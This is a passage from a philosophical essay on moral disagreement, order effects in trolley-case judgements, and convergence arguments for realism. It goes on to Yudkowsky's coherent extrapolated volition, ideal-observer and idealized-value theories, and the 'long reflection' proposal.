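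Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine variants of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the first case (98 seconds instead of 49). The extra thought changed their judgements, since fewer of them rated the two cases alike (39% against 54%), but it did not detectably reduce the effect of order. Expertise did not detectably reduce it either. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the cases alike when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This gap was larger than among other philosophers, but the comparison is uncertain because there were only 99 specialists.

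The order of the cases affected even the 40% of philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about them. This partly answers the objection that a minute and a half isn't reflection, at least not the kind that takes a philosopher years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman partly agree with the objection. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on these cases, to change her verdict because the order changed.

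Another reply is that order can matter for good reasons. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that Switch also involves killing one person to save five, and may reasonably think worse of it. Participants who read Switch first had to rate it before they knew about Push, so perhaps they would have revised their answer afterwards.

Asking people what they endorse after they have seen every case is therefore a better test, and the evidence from it is mixed. At the end of both experiments, participants considered a version of the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to kill someone as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, philosophers' support for the doctrine was 62% or 46%, depending on the order of the cases. In 2015 it was about the same in either order, at 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch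 second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that only 66 of their philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. They also found that reading Push rather than Drop affected philosophers' views on a different principle, about harming people face to face.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported a related effect, that philosophers' moral judgements, like other people's, depend on whether they imagine themselves or somebody else acting. The philosophers' bias was about as large as the other participants' but ran in the opposite direction. According to a guest post on Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the order effects.

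The 2020 survey provides a check with many more philosophers, because it included both the trolley question and a new one about pushing a man off a footbridge. Among those who would not push him, 84% would divert the trolley if asked about it first, but only 67% if asked about the footbridge first. Order effects this strong may be rare, however. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions, such as personal identity and teletransportation, and found no reliable effect in any.

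The footbridge question also complicates the comparison with 2009, because the earlier survey did not include it. About 72% of those who took a side on the footbridge case would not push. Among them, seeing that case first lowered willingness to divert the trolley by 16.5 points, which is about 12 points across everyone who took a side. If half the respondents saw it first, adding the question would have lowered the overall figure by about six points. Among repeat respondents who took a side on the trolley, the share willing to divert it also fell by six points, from 92% to 86%. This was their largest shift on any question, and it may be due entirely to the change in the questionnaire.

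How long these effects last matters for path dependence. An effect that fades within hours cannot explain why one generation disagrees with another, unless people turn their early verdicts into principles and use those principles to decide later cases. A generation that argued about Push first might then hold a stricter view of killing than one that began with Switch, even after both had discussed the same cases. The 2012 result suggests that this can happen, but the 2015 result gives some reason to doubt it. No one has followed philosophers for long enough to find out.

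In 2020, 70% of the philosophers surveyed said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% said they cannot.

### From agreement to truth

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that agreement among reflective people would support moral realism. Moral argument has ended disputes that once looked hopeless, such as those over slavery and women's rights, and Smith infers that fully rational people would converge on the rest. He thinks the best explanation of such agreement is that argument leads people towards "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths", meaning truths that we can discover by reasoning alone. Physicists' growing agreement similarly suggests that there is something for them to discover.

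Michael Huemer has added that the trend extends across many issues and countries. Over the centuries people have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the subjection of women, and views on these issues have nearly always moved in the same direction. He thinks slavery ended because it was unjust and people came to see this.

Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, but argues that the agreement may have "arational" causes, meaning causes that are not reasons for the shared view. An argument can persuade people because the speaker is eloquent or good-looking. People can also come to agree because they dislike standing out. In an experiment from the 1930s, participants watched a spot of light in a dark room and gave very different estimates of how far it moved, but their estimates converged once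 they had to give them in front of a group.

People can come to agree without being persuaded by arguments. A society may need shared rules much as a football team needs shirts of one colour, when it hardly matters which colour. Rulers can also give people a financial reason to adopt their outlook, whether or not people find it convincing. Hassan's example is the special tax that Islamic states charged non-Muslims. The descendants of those who adopted the outlook could then grow up believing it sincerely.

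Realists reply that unrelated local accidents could not produce such a broad trend in one direction. Hassan agrees that a broad trend needs a broad explanation but thinks one common cause could provide it without any moral facts. Nietzsche, for instance, traced the rise of equality as a value to the resentment of oppressed people, who were protected by a morality that restrained the strong. Such a value would keep spreading as long as it served its purpose.

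Such explanations undermine Smith's argument only if they are reasonably likely, so Hassan claims too much in saying that their mere possibility is enough. Someone who comes home to a broken window and a missing television can reasonably infer a burglary, although a gust of wind and a forgetful friend could explain the same facts. Hassan doesn't defend Nietzsche's explanation. But he is right that realists need detailed history to show that good arguments changed people's minds. Noonan's account of usury shows how hard this can be, because the arguments improved at the same time as many people came to benefit from accepting them.

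Hassan also rejects Huemer's claim that if moral disagreement would be evidence against realism, agreement must be evidence for it. As a point about probability, Huemer is right. If a result would lower the probability of a theory, the absence of that result has to raise it. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose that lasting agreement is 90% likely if realism is true and 70% likely if it is false, because conformity and self-interest would often produce it anyway. Then

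agreement multiplies the odds of realism by 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.3
no agreement multiplies them by 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33

With these made-up numbers, agreement would support realism only slightly, while continued disagreement would weaken the case for it considerably. The more easily arational causes can produce agreement, the less that agreement supports realism.

### Who becomes a philosopher

Hassan restricts his argument to ordinary people and says it does not obviously apply to moral philosophers. Philosophers seem a better test of Smith's idea, because they know the arguments and nobody penalizes them for their conclusions. But they chose their profession and were selected for it, and most of them trained in similar places.

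Religion shows how much selection could matter. In 2020, 67% of respondents were atheists and 19% were theists, and theists were much less likely to think abortion permissible. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of non-theists and 30% of theists think it permissible. If four fifths of philosophers are non-theists, 82% of the profession will think so, which is about the share in the survey. If only half are non-theists, the figure will be about 63%, even if nobody reasons differently. But philosophers may have become atheists because of good arguments, in which case their agreement on abortion would partly result from reflection.

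The same difficulty affects specialists. Among philosophers of religion, 78% of those who took a side were theists, against 17% of other philosophers. We can't determine from the survey whether believers are drawn to the subject or studying it persuades people. Nor can we determine whether philosophers become moral realists through their studies or people who already believe in moral truths are more inclined to become philosophers. Temperament may matter too. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion, which is partly heritable, predicted experts' judgements on those subjects.

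Shared training is harder to assess. About two thirds of the respondents who named the country of their doctorate had earned it in the United States, and more than 80% of those who named a tradition called themselves analytic philosophers. They will have read many of the same papers and perhaps met the same cases in the same order. Shared training is usually less of a concern in physics, because physicists largely agree about which experiments would settle a dispute, so a student can find out that her teachers were wrong. Philosophers do not agree even on whether to trust intuitions. In 2020, 50% counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful methods and 29% rejected it.

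Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who did not learn from one another. If Buddhist and Confucian scholars independently reached the same verdict on capital punishment from their own texts, their agreement would add more to the realist's case than that of another thousand graduates of American philosophy departments. The survey had no questions from non-Western traditions, because Bourget and Chalmers could not find any that enough of their respondents would recognise.

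## Coherent extrapolated volition: working out in advance what reflection would conclude

A survey records only what people think after the reflection they have had time for. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) suggested working out what they would think after much more. He wanted a goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, and he did not think anyone alive was wise enough to write one. So the AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes they would share.

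In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

Other cases require more than knowing the facts. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. He really hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he became less hateful, as he hopes to, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the clause about growing up together because people form their views in company, and what Fred would conclude alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to what he would conclude among other people.

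Yudkowsky offered three measures of how far to trust such predictions. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when the most anyone can say is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how far his wishes contradict each other, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. At a short distance, he would readily agree. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first, and then the result would seem obvious. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

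Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them, but distance is useful for comparing generations. For the bishops of 1908, accepting contraception was perhaps a medium-distance conclusion. Their conference took 22 years to reach it, and Furse never did.

The measures also affect how boldly the AI should act. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying it. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It should also do more than count how many people hold a wish, since a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

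Two days later he had second thoughts about building such rules into the first version. If people can change a rule only by compromise, they may never get rid of compromise. He now wanted the first version mainly to work out what people would want in its place. That replacement might not be based on predicting their wishes at all.

### Would the wishes agree?

Yudkowsky expects some agreement because the wishes of enemies who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. He also expects some disputes to disappear once people know more and think better. Where people still disagree, the AI should leave the matter open, and if they agree on nothing, it should shut down safely.

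A forum post titled *CEV* argues that coherence gets harder the further we extrapolate, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes do. One reader suggested first finding out what people already agree on and extrapolating only from that. This would help at the start, but people who agree today can still disagree later. For example, two people who love everyone may disagree about abortion, and more love might not settle it.

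Giving weight to strong wishes causes trouble of its own. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, suggests a kind of parliament in which people can spend their limited influence on what matters most to them. A note added in 2023 and signed with Yudkowsky's initials accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one version of this. In that version, bargaining starts from a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth

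0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the other 99%. They would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand almost the whole future in return for leaving them alone. The note adds that building the system was probably never a good idea for humans of ordinary intelligence.

### What the ancient Greeks should have done

Yudkowsky's main motive was to stop any one era from making its values permanent. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligent AI. If they had given it their own values, they would have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. The example raises the question of what they should have done instead.

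They would have had to tell the machine, in general terms, which changes in values count as improvements, such as changes that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. They could not just tell it to do what is right, because a machine needs a question it can compute. Letting its values change at random would be no better, since most changes are not improvements. They also could not ask it to predict what people would believe in a thousand years, because by then people might have tampered with their brains to make themselves blissful.

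Yudkowsky makes a similar argument by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to worry about their mistakes, and who wonder what advice they would give an atheist American building the same machine. The American would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The best advice he might take is to extrapolate everyone's wishes, and he would advise them to do the same.

This is a good argument for a fair procedure, but it appeals partly because nobody knows the result yet. The programmers accept the plan because they expect everyone to embrace Islam after enough reflection. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this, so the result will disappoint at least one side.

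The Greeks might override the result if they saw it before putting it into effect, because the absence of glorious deaths would appal them. But if they refused to look, they might miss a fault in the machine that would destroy them. Yudkowsky considered appointing a single "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 would object to much of it. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage and perhaps wonder whether ending slavery had been wise.

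He is sure that something about even a very good future would horrify us. If so, good and bad futures alike would horrify us, and our horror would be only weak evidence that the extrapolation had gone wrong and no evidence that it had gone right. Like the nobleman's wife, the judge would have to decide whether the people she is looking at have been corrupted or persuaded, but they would be strangers to her.

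*Value evolution*, another forum post, says the appeal of coherent extrapolated volition depends on assuming that morality has improved over time and that it improved because people came closer to reflective equilibrium. The history of usury suggests that it is hard to show that reflection was responsible, even when people's reasons got better.

#### The dead and the unborn

Arbital's proposal would include everyone now alive and leave out the dead. The living are a simple group that people can agree on without conflict. If the living would, on reflection, want to include the dead, they can still do so, and the dead cannot object in the meantime.

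A reader replied that other groups are just as natural. Someone old-fashioned might want to give equal weight to every human who has ever lived, and a woman with many children might want to give weight to people who would have been born later. Jefferson would have approved of leaving out the dead, but Arbital's reason for doing so seems to be convenience rather than justice, since a dead person's inability to protest does not show that her wishes count for nothing.

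The outcome also depends on when the system is run. If the ancient Greeks had run it, it would have extrapolated from their values. The date would not matter if people from every era would reach the same conclusions, as some supporters hope. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a question about a mathematical game. With enough education, the hunter-gatherer might come to share the scientist's interests, but the education might just have replaced his interests with hers.

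Yudkowsky also guessed that whatever replaced his system might include permanent rights, which would hold even if people later changed their minds. If it did, the extrapolated selves of one generation would be able to lock in their values, although the proposal was meant to stop any one generation from doing so.

### Advice to Archimedes

Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) examines the Greeks' problem from the position of a modern person trying to advise them. It imagines a telephone to Archimedes that transmits your method of thinking rather than your words. If you tell him that women should have the vote, he hears advice to install a virtuous tyrant, because you looked up what your culture considers good government and the device sends him the result of looking that up in his own culture.

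Arguing doesn't help either. If you build a careful philosophical case for equality before the law, Archimedes hears one for the privileges of wealthy male landowners. He receives the method you used, which was to start with a conclusion your society already accepts and look for ways to support it. Even if you describe the scientific method, he hears his own culture's view of how to gain knowledge.

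Somebody must once have turned against slavery without already wanting to, and they can't have done it by looking for arguments against slavery. As the essay puts it, "If you know your desired moral destination, you are already there." But if you have seriously wondered whether your society's way of testing beliefs is sound, Archimedes will hear serious doubts about his own society's way.

The follow-up, *Chronophone Motivations*, explains that the story is really about the present. If there were an easy method for starting a moral revolution without knowing where it would lead, we could use it today. So the useful question is which ways of thinking are worth following when we don't know where they will lead.

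This is a demanding test for anyone designing an extrapolation. The bishops at both Lambeth Conferences thought they were applying Christian principles to modern conditions, so an instruction to do that would not have helped the bishops of 1908 foresee the position taken in 1930. Doubt passes the test, but it can undermine good views as well as bad ones. Someone today who seriously doubted that slavery is wrong would be heard in Syracuse as doubting that it is right, and we would welcome only the second doubt.

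Some readers complained that there is no single correct translation. Advice to explore space might reach Archimedes as advice to explore the seas, or as advice to do more of whatever had already made the Greeks successful, such as philosophy. The result depends on how abstractly we describe the method, which is the same difficulty Hanson raised about preserving someone's love of a song.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisers

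Philosophers had defended similar ideas long before 2004. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, has no interests or passions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups such theories with divine command theories, since both explain morality in terms of someone's responses.

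Richard Brandt looked instead to each person's own desires. In 1979 he called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. A man who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his fear this way.

Peter Railton asked in 1986 what a fully informed version of a person would want his actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk may make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. What the informed self wants for himself doesn't count, because his knowledge changes what he needs. Someone who knows the way, for example, doesn't need a map but would want his lost self to have one.

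Yudkowsky denied in 2004 that his system would have any moral authority, and said he would feel no duty to agree with it. Arbital makes a more ambitious claim, connecting the system with the theory that when people ask what is right, they are asking what they would want if they knew all the facts, had considered every argument, and had perfect self-knowledge and self-control. This makes the system closely related to the older theories, so objections to them are relevant here too.

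David Sobel doubted in 1994 that anyone could have the information an ideal adviser needs. To compare possible lives, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. But an Amish woman's experience may depend partly on not knowing what other lives are like, so an adviser who remembers a dozen other lives couldn't experience hers as she does. We could make the adviser forget everything before living each life and restore her memories at the end, but she would then judge all the lives by one set of tastes, which may not be the tastes anyone had while living them.

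Sobel also feared that an adviser with a far richer mind might regard her actual self much as we would regard ourselves after a serious brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. One Arbital reader suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original person could gain with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see her actual self as misinformed rather than beyond help. But this condition may not rule out much if the time is unlimited.

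Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995 that what people learn from an experience depends on their character, so a timid person and a reckless one would learn different things from the same week at sea. Nobody could have all the characters needed to appreciate every possible life. Even if we imagine someone who could, it is unclear why an actual person should care what this stranger recommends.

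Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why such theories appeal to improved conditions. Fresh batteries make a watch more likely to show the correct time, because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch made it noon by showing noon, its reading would be right however weak the batteries were. Realists can say that better conditions similarly help us to see what is valuable. People who think that our attitudes make things valuable can't say this, so they need another reason not to settle for the attitudes we have.

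Sobel replied that someone who misunderstands what he wants doesn't really want that thing. A man who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, has no desire for petrol. This seems right, and it applies to the example of Lonnie's milk. It does not obviously apply to calmness, empathy or a hundred years of further thought, which do more than inform people about the things they want. Enoch was not satisfied either, and his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returns to the fact that these theories count only some of our responses.

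Another defence compares value with colour. Perhaps a tomato is red because of how it looks to people, but we still ask how it looks in daylight to someone with normal eyesight. However, while people agree well enough about daylight, Furse and Singer would not agree about the moral equivalent of daylight, because Furse trusted feelings of repugnance and Singer does not.

### The enhanced self

Carlsmith (2021) develops this last worry at length in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would have a certain attitude to it after some process of idealisation. The "because" distinguishes this view from realism. A realist can also believe that ideally informed people would want what is good, but she thinks they would want it because they had noticed that it was good.

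Carlsmith had more or less accepted this view. He starts to doubt it because he thinks nobody like us could have full information, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" shows the original Joe his ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce around among tiny mirror-like machines. They are computing something that the original Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is kind of like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and admits that it probably isn't conscious.

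Suppose the original could create this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be a ridiculously serious mistake. The original knows that he would agree if he went through the same process, but he still doesn't know whether to trust it. Yudkowsky would call this a long-distance volition. He could imagine turning the world over to one, but would want a reason he could understand.

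The problem arises even for ordinary human minds. Suppose a certain novel, free of false statements and errors of logic, turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks the novel would brainwash her, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. Does her ideal self read the book? Carlsmith asks the same question about a machine that produces bliss and leads everyone who tries it to regard time in the machine as the highest good.

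One test, which he discussed with Carl Shulman, is whether the method would have worked whatever its message. A speaker who could persuade you of anything should worry you. But the test can't be the whole answer. People who grow up in one town come to love it, and would have loved another if they had grown up there, yet few of us think they were tricked. The test would also cast doubt on much of any generation's morality, because most people first learned theirs from whoever happened to bring them up. And it could miss harmful ideas, since some may persuade people because of what they say.

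### Choosing the procedure

If some processes lead to insight and others to brainwashing, a theory of this kind needs a way to distinguish them. Carlsmith considers three.

The theory could specify a procedure that is right for everyone, whatever their attitudes. The best candidate is full information, which appeals partly because it prevents mistakes like Lonnie's. But Carlsmith thinks idealisers want much more than this. They want the procedure to turn a person's conflicting intuitions and desires into a coherent set of values, and facts alone won't do that. If a person can't work out how to weigh loyalty against honesty from what she knows now, it is hard to see how she could work it out from complete knowledge.

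He also finds it odd to ask what an ant would value if it had full information. We could perhaps build a godlike mind out of an ant, but few people would ask it how to treat ants. It isn't obvious why the galaxy-sized mind has more authority over the human it started from than this mind has over the ant.

Then there is path dependence. Suppose a woman's view is at 0 on some scale. One book argues for 10 and another for −10, and each book moves her halfway from her current view to the author's:

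first book, then second: 0 → 5 → −2.5
second book, then first: 0 → −5 → 2.5

She has read the same two books in each case but ends up on opposite sides. If she keeps rereading them in turn, her view ends up swinging between about 3.3 and −3.3, depending on which she read last. If she gave both books equal weight, she would end up at 0 in either order. So her conclusion depends on how she weighs new arguments against old ones, and if she reads a book about how to do this, she will have to weigh that too.

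Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that ethics could borrow the standards that work in science and mathematics. But scientists value simplicity because simple theories have, they hope, often turned out to be true. If there are no independent truths about value, that reason doesn't apply to moral principles.

The theory could instead use whatever procedure the person favours. Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wished we were does this to some extent. Carlsmith thinks it gives too much power to one group of attitudes. If Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire, why should the second desire win, when both are just desires? Most of us think it should, but we may be relying on our own view that cruelty is bad. People are also torn about how to reflect, not only about what to conclude. And if their favourite procedure defines what is right for them,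 they can't be wrong about the procedure, even if it locks in their current beliefs and never lets them learn that those beliefs are false.

We want to tell this man that he would choose differently if he were better informed. This suggests that the theory should use the procedure he would favour after idealisation, but that is circular, because we would first have to know which idealisation to use. Requiring that the person approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help, because brainwashing can pass that test, as when a man reprogrammed to care only about paperclips is grateful to whoever reprogrammed him.

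Checking the procedure more carefully doesn't end the search either, because each checker could make a mistake that another would catch. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, and ten more approved every step, he would still wonder why not use a hundred copies and a billion years.

#### Living with several answers

Carlsmith allows that this might not matter much, since different procedures might converge. Even if they don't, almost none of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly sure that these would be mistakes for him. The selves could agree that some choices are wrong without agreeing on which is best.

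But Carlsmith does not think any of them can settle the matter for him. A friend was upset by the idea that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject this self and the process that produced it. What we would become under certain conditions is one more fact about us, and we still have to decide how to respond to it. He thinks such choices partly create the standards by which we judge ourselves, but admits he has not worked out how these choices differ from arbitrary ones.

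This is honest, but it loses much of the account of error that anti-realists wanted from idealisation. If someone may reject any verdict she dislikes, she can still be wrong about facts and consequences, but it is harder to say how she could be wrong about her deepest values.

### One small step at a time

A commenter on the essay agreed that idealisation fails as a definition of what is good, but defended it as a guide. We can describe versions of ourselves that we would trust more than our present selves, such as people who no longer face extinction or destructive conflict. Those people could then work out how to improve their thinking further. Each version would approve the next small change, so nobody would have to go straight to Galaxy Joe.

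Carlsmith replied that this was a reasonable version of the idea, and that he would defer to it rather than to our present selves, even about how to continue. The two hardly disagree, since the commenter had already conceded that after a few steps there are no more obvious improvements, and it is again hard to say which kind of idealisation is best. Even the early steps involve value judgements, because they can shift the balance of power between groups or between one person's conflicting desires.

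The steps make a person more likely to understand each change before it happens, which is an advantage over Galaxy Joe. But, as with Gandhi and the pills, each version of her may approve the next without the original person approving the last. We could let the original person veto any step that takes her too far from where she began. That would protect her from the egoist's novel, but it would also block any conclusion she could not accept at the outset, including some of the corrections she was hoping for.

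Another reader wondered whether the theory could serve as a stopgap until philosophers understand morality better. Carlsmith once thought something similar, reasoning that if there are moral facts, reflecting as well as we can is our best chance of finding them, and if there aren't, the result of that reflection is what matters. He now doubts that "reflecting as well as we can" refers to one definite procedure that we can take for granted.

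### Two generations with two ideals

Suppose these doubts are justified and no procedure is uniquely correct. One procedure might count deep feelings of repugnance as moral evidence, while another discounts them, as Singer would. Suppose also that anyone who follows the first condemns contraception and anyone who follows the second accepts it. If the earlier generation favours the first procedure on reflection and the later generation favours the second, each is right by its own idealisation, and each can attribute the other's conclusion to bad reflection. Path dependence could divide them even if they both followed the same procedure.

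This view differs from simple relativism because a generation can agree with itself and still be wrong. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people are natural slaves. A Greek whose support for slavery really rested on that belief would have been wrong by his own idealisation, because better information would have changed his mind. Idealisation can therefore settle reversals that come from ignorance or poor reasoning. It settles fewer of the harder cases, where reversals come from different starting values or standards of reflection.

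Even if each generation is right by its own ideals, they can't both have the laws they want. Yudkowsky saw that different acceptable definitions of the starting point might lead to different stable results, each best by its own criterion. He was content with any of them, as long as we end up in a nice place to live. His position is easier to accept if the two ideal futures are both pleasant than if each contains something the other generation regards as a grave wrong.

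The generations might at least agree on what to rule out, which would fit Yudkowsky's idea that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. For example, hardly anyone in any century has wanted universal famine. But the Church has reversed itself on whether rulers must suppress heresy, so the prohibitions that all generations share may be few.

Some people would rather negotiate the terms openly than leave them to a prediction. *Time to think about ASI constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Yudkowsky's proposal as an earlier attempt with limitations, and treats clarifying terms as part of drafting. The drafters of such a constitution can at least debate their choices with each other, but they will still have to decide how easily their successors may amend it, and their successors cannot take part in that debate.

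## The long reflection: a proposal to settle values before acting on them

Humanity could spend much longer thinking about its values and put off its biggest decisions until it has finished, rather than asking a machine to predict what people would conclude. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord call this the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of the idea, including two interviews with MacAskill.

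Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or some other permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. Then they reflect on what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards make choices they cannot undo, such as settling other star systems or redesigning human biology.

MacAskill's main reason for a long reflection is humanity's moral record. Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about morality, yet he defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as bad. If people settled space now, they would take those mistakes with them. He imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and elsewhere suggests a million. Ord thinks centuries might be enough. He compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects lasted for centuries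 while ordinary life went on.

These periods seem less excessive if humanity might last a billion years. Ten thousand years would then be like seven hours in an 80-year life, and a million years like a month. MacAskill compares such a period with the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career.

He calls it reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. AIs could supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but people would make the judgements, or at most hand them over very gradually. He would commit in advance only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge, more empathy and more time.

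### When may anyone stop?

A long reflection of ten thousand years would span about 400 generations. If each generation can overturn the last one's conclusions, as the bishops did at Lambeth, then any generation that acts irreversibly risks acting on a view that later ones would have rejected. But a generation that waits until it is certain its successors would agree will never act. The people doing the reflecting therefore need a stopping rule, a test of when they have thought enough.

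If the value of the future is spread evenly over a billion years, reflecting for 10,000 years before acting loses only 0.001% of it, and even a slightly better final choice would make up for that. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a similar argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks reducing existential risk by a couple of per cent is worth a delay of millennia. But if the chance of extinction is one in a million each year, it adds up to about 1% over 10,000 years, which is a thousand times the loss from the delay itself. This is why Ord puts security first. It also suggests that people should keep reflecting only while they are more likely to correct a serious mistake than to die out first. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance that another century of philosophy will correct such a mistake.

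Ord says people need only be confident in "the broad shape of what we are aiming at", and don't need a final answer before every step. This would help if generations mostly disagreed about details, but the reversals on slavery and religious liberty were about the broad shape.

He also told an interviewer that the reflection should aim for a consensus of the kind we would expect people in a thousand years to share. We could turn this into a rule and act only once an agreement has actually lasted a thousand years, or 40 generations. Suppose we start with no idea how often such agreements break down, and treat every chance of reversal per generation, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. If an agreement has lasted n generations, the chance that it will last m more is then

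(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n at 40, the agreement has a 41/81 chance, or about 51%, of lasting another thousand years. Its chance of lasting another million years, less time than Ord thinks it would take to reach other galaxies, is about 0.1%. The odds improve if reversals become rarer as reflection goes on, but we would need evidence of that other than the agreement's age. The doctrine that rulers should suppress heresy lasted about 1,200 years, so it would have passed the thousand-year test.

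For choices that would close off many others, such as deliberate extinction, Ord suggests requiring a large supermajority. This requirement favours the status quo, including any mistakes in it. If Ireland had required a two-thirds majority to amend its constitution, the abortion clause would have narrowly passed in 1983 and narrowly survived in 2018. The bias is easier to defend when the proposal is irreversible, because people who wait can still act later. But a single vote records the opinion of only one electorate, so a better rule might require two or three supermajorities, each a generation or more apart. People who had no say in the first vote would then have to agree as well. Under this rule, the Irish clause would have failed at the second vote.

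Or people could take reversible steps first. Ord proposes minimising lock-in, and considers whether this principle might be the only thing worth locking in. He prefers softer commitments, like a constitution that is very hard but not impossible to change, in case a forbidden option turns out to be right. One commenter in the forum discussion says that people could allow many changes during the reflection that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as they refuse any that are irreversible in principle. Another replies that reversibility depends on how much people would have to sacrifice to undo a change, and that if we ignore the sacrifice, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. People could in principle abandon a planet they had settled, but those born there would probably object. A series of small steps can also remove the wish to go back, as in the example of Gandhi and the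 pills.

### Could the world wait?

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that people could not become safe without first making the choices they were supposed to reflect on. To remove the risk of nuclear war, they might need a world government or a power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. MacAskill hopes some of the reflectors will have enhanced their intellects, but whether to alter human nature is one of the main questions they would discuss.

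Stocker also doubts that anyone could keep the reflection going. Some 500 generations would have to give up benefits for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. If the first group to settle the galaxy would gain a huge advantage, every group has a reason to break the agreement before another does. The more likely a breach is, the less anyone gains by keeping the agreement. Stocker thinks only authoritarian institutions could prevent this, and setting those up would be another momentous decision made too early.

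Ord anticipated part of the objection. He wants only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he accepts locking in a few constraints to prevent worse lock-in later. This is sensible, but even a few rules are a large commitment if they must hold for centuries against the interests of powerful states. *Long reflection*, an entry in the forum's wiki, suggests that security and reflection may not be separate stages, because people often have to give up some options to make the world safer. They would then have to do much of their reflecting while they acted.

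Hanson attacked the proposal in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2021). He argues that many small local choices, as well as a few grand decisions, cause irreversible change, because choices that push in the same direction add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war. The pause would also change the people living through it, who would get used to a static world of debate about values and might come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Stocker similarly asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

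Hanson's point is a particular problem for the thousand-year test. In a society that has kept everything else unchanged, an opinion may last because nothing has disturbed it.

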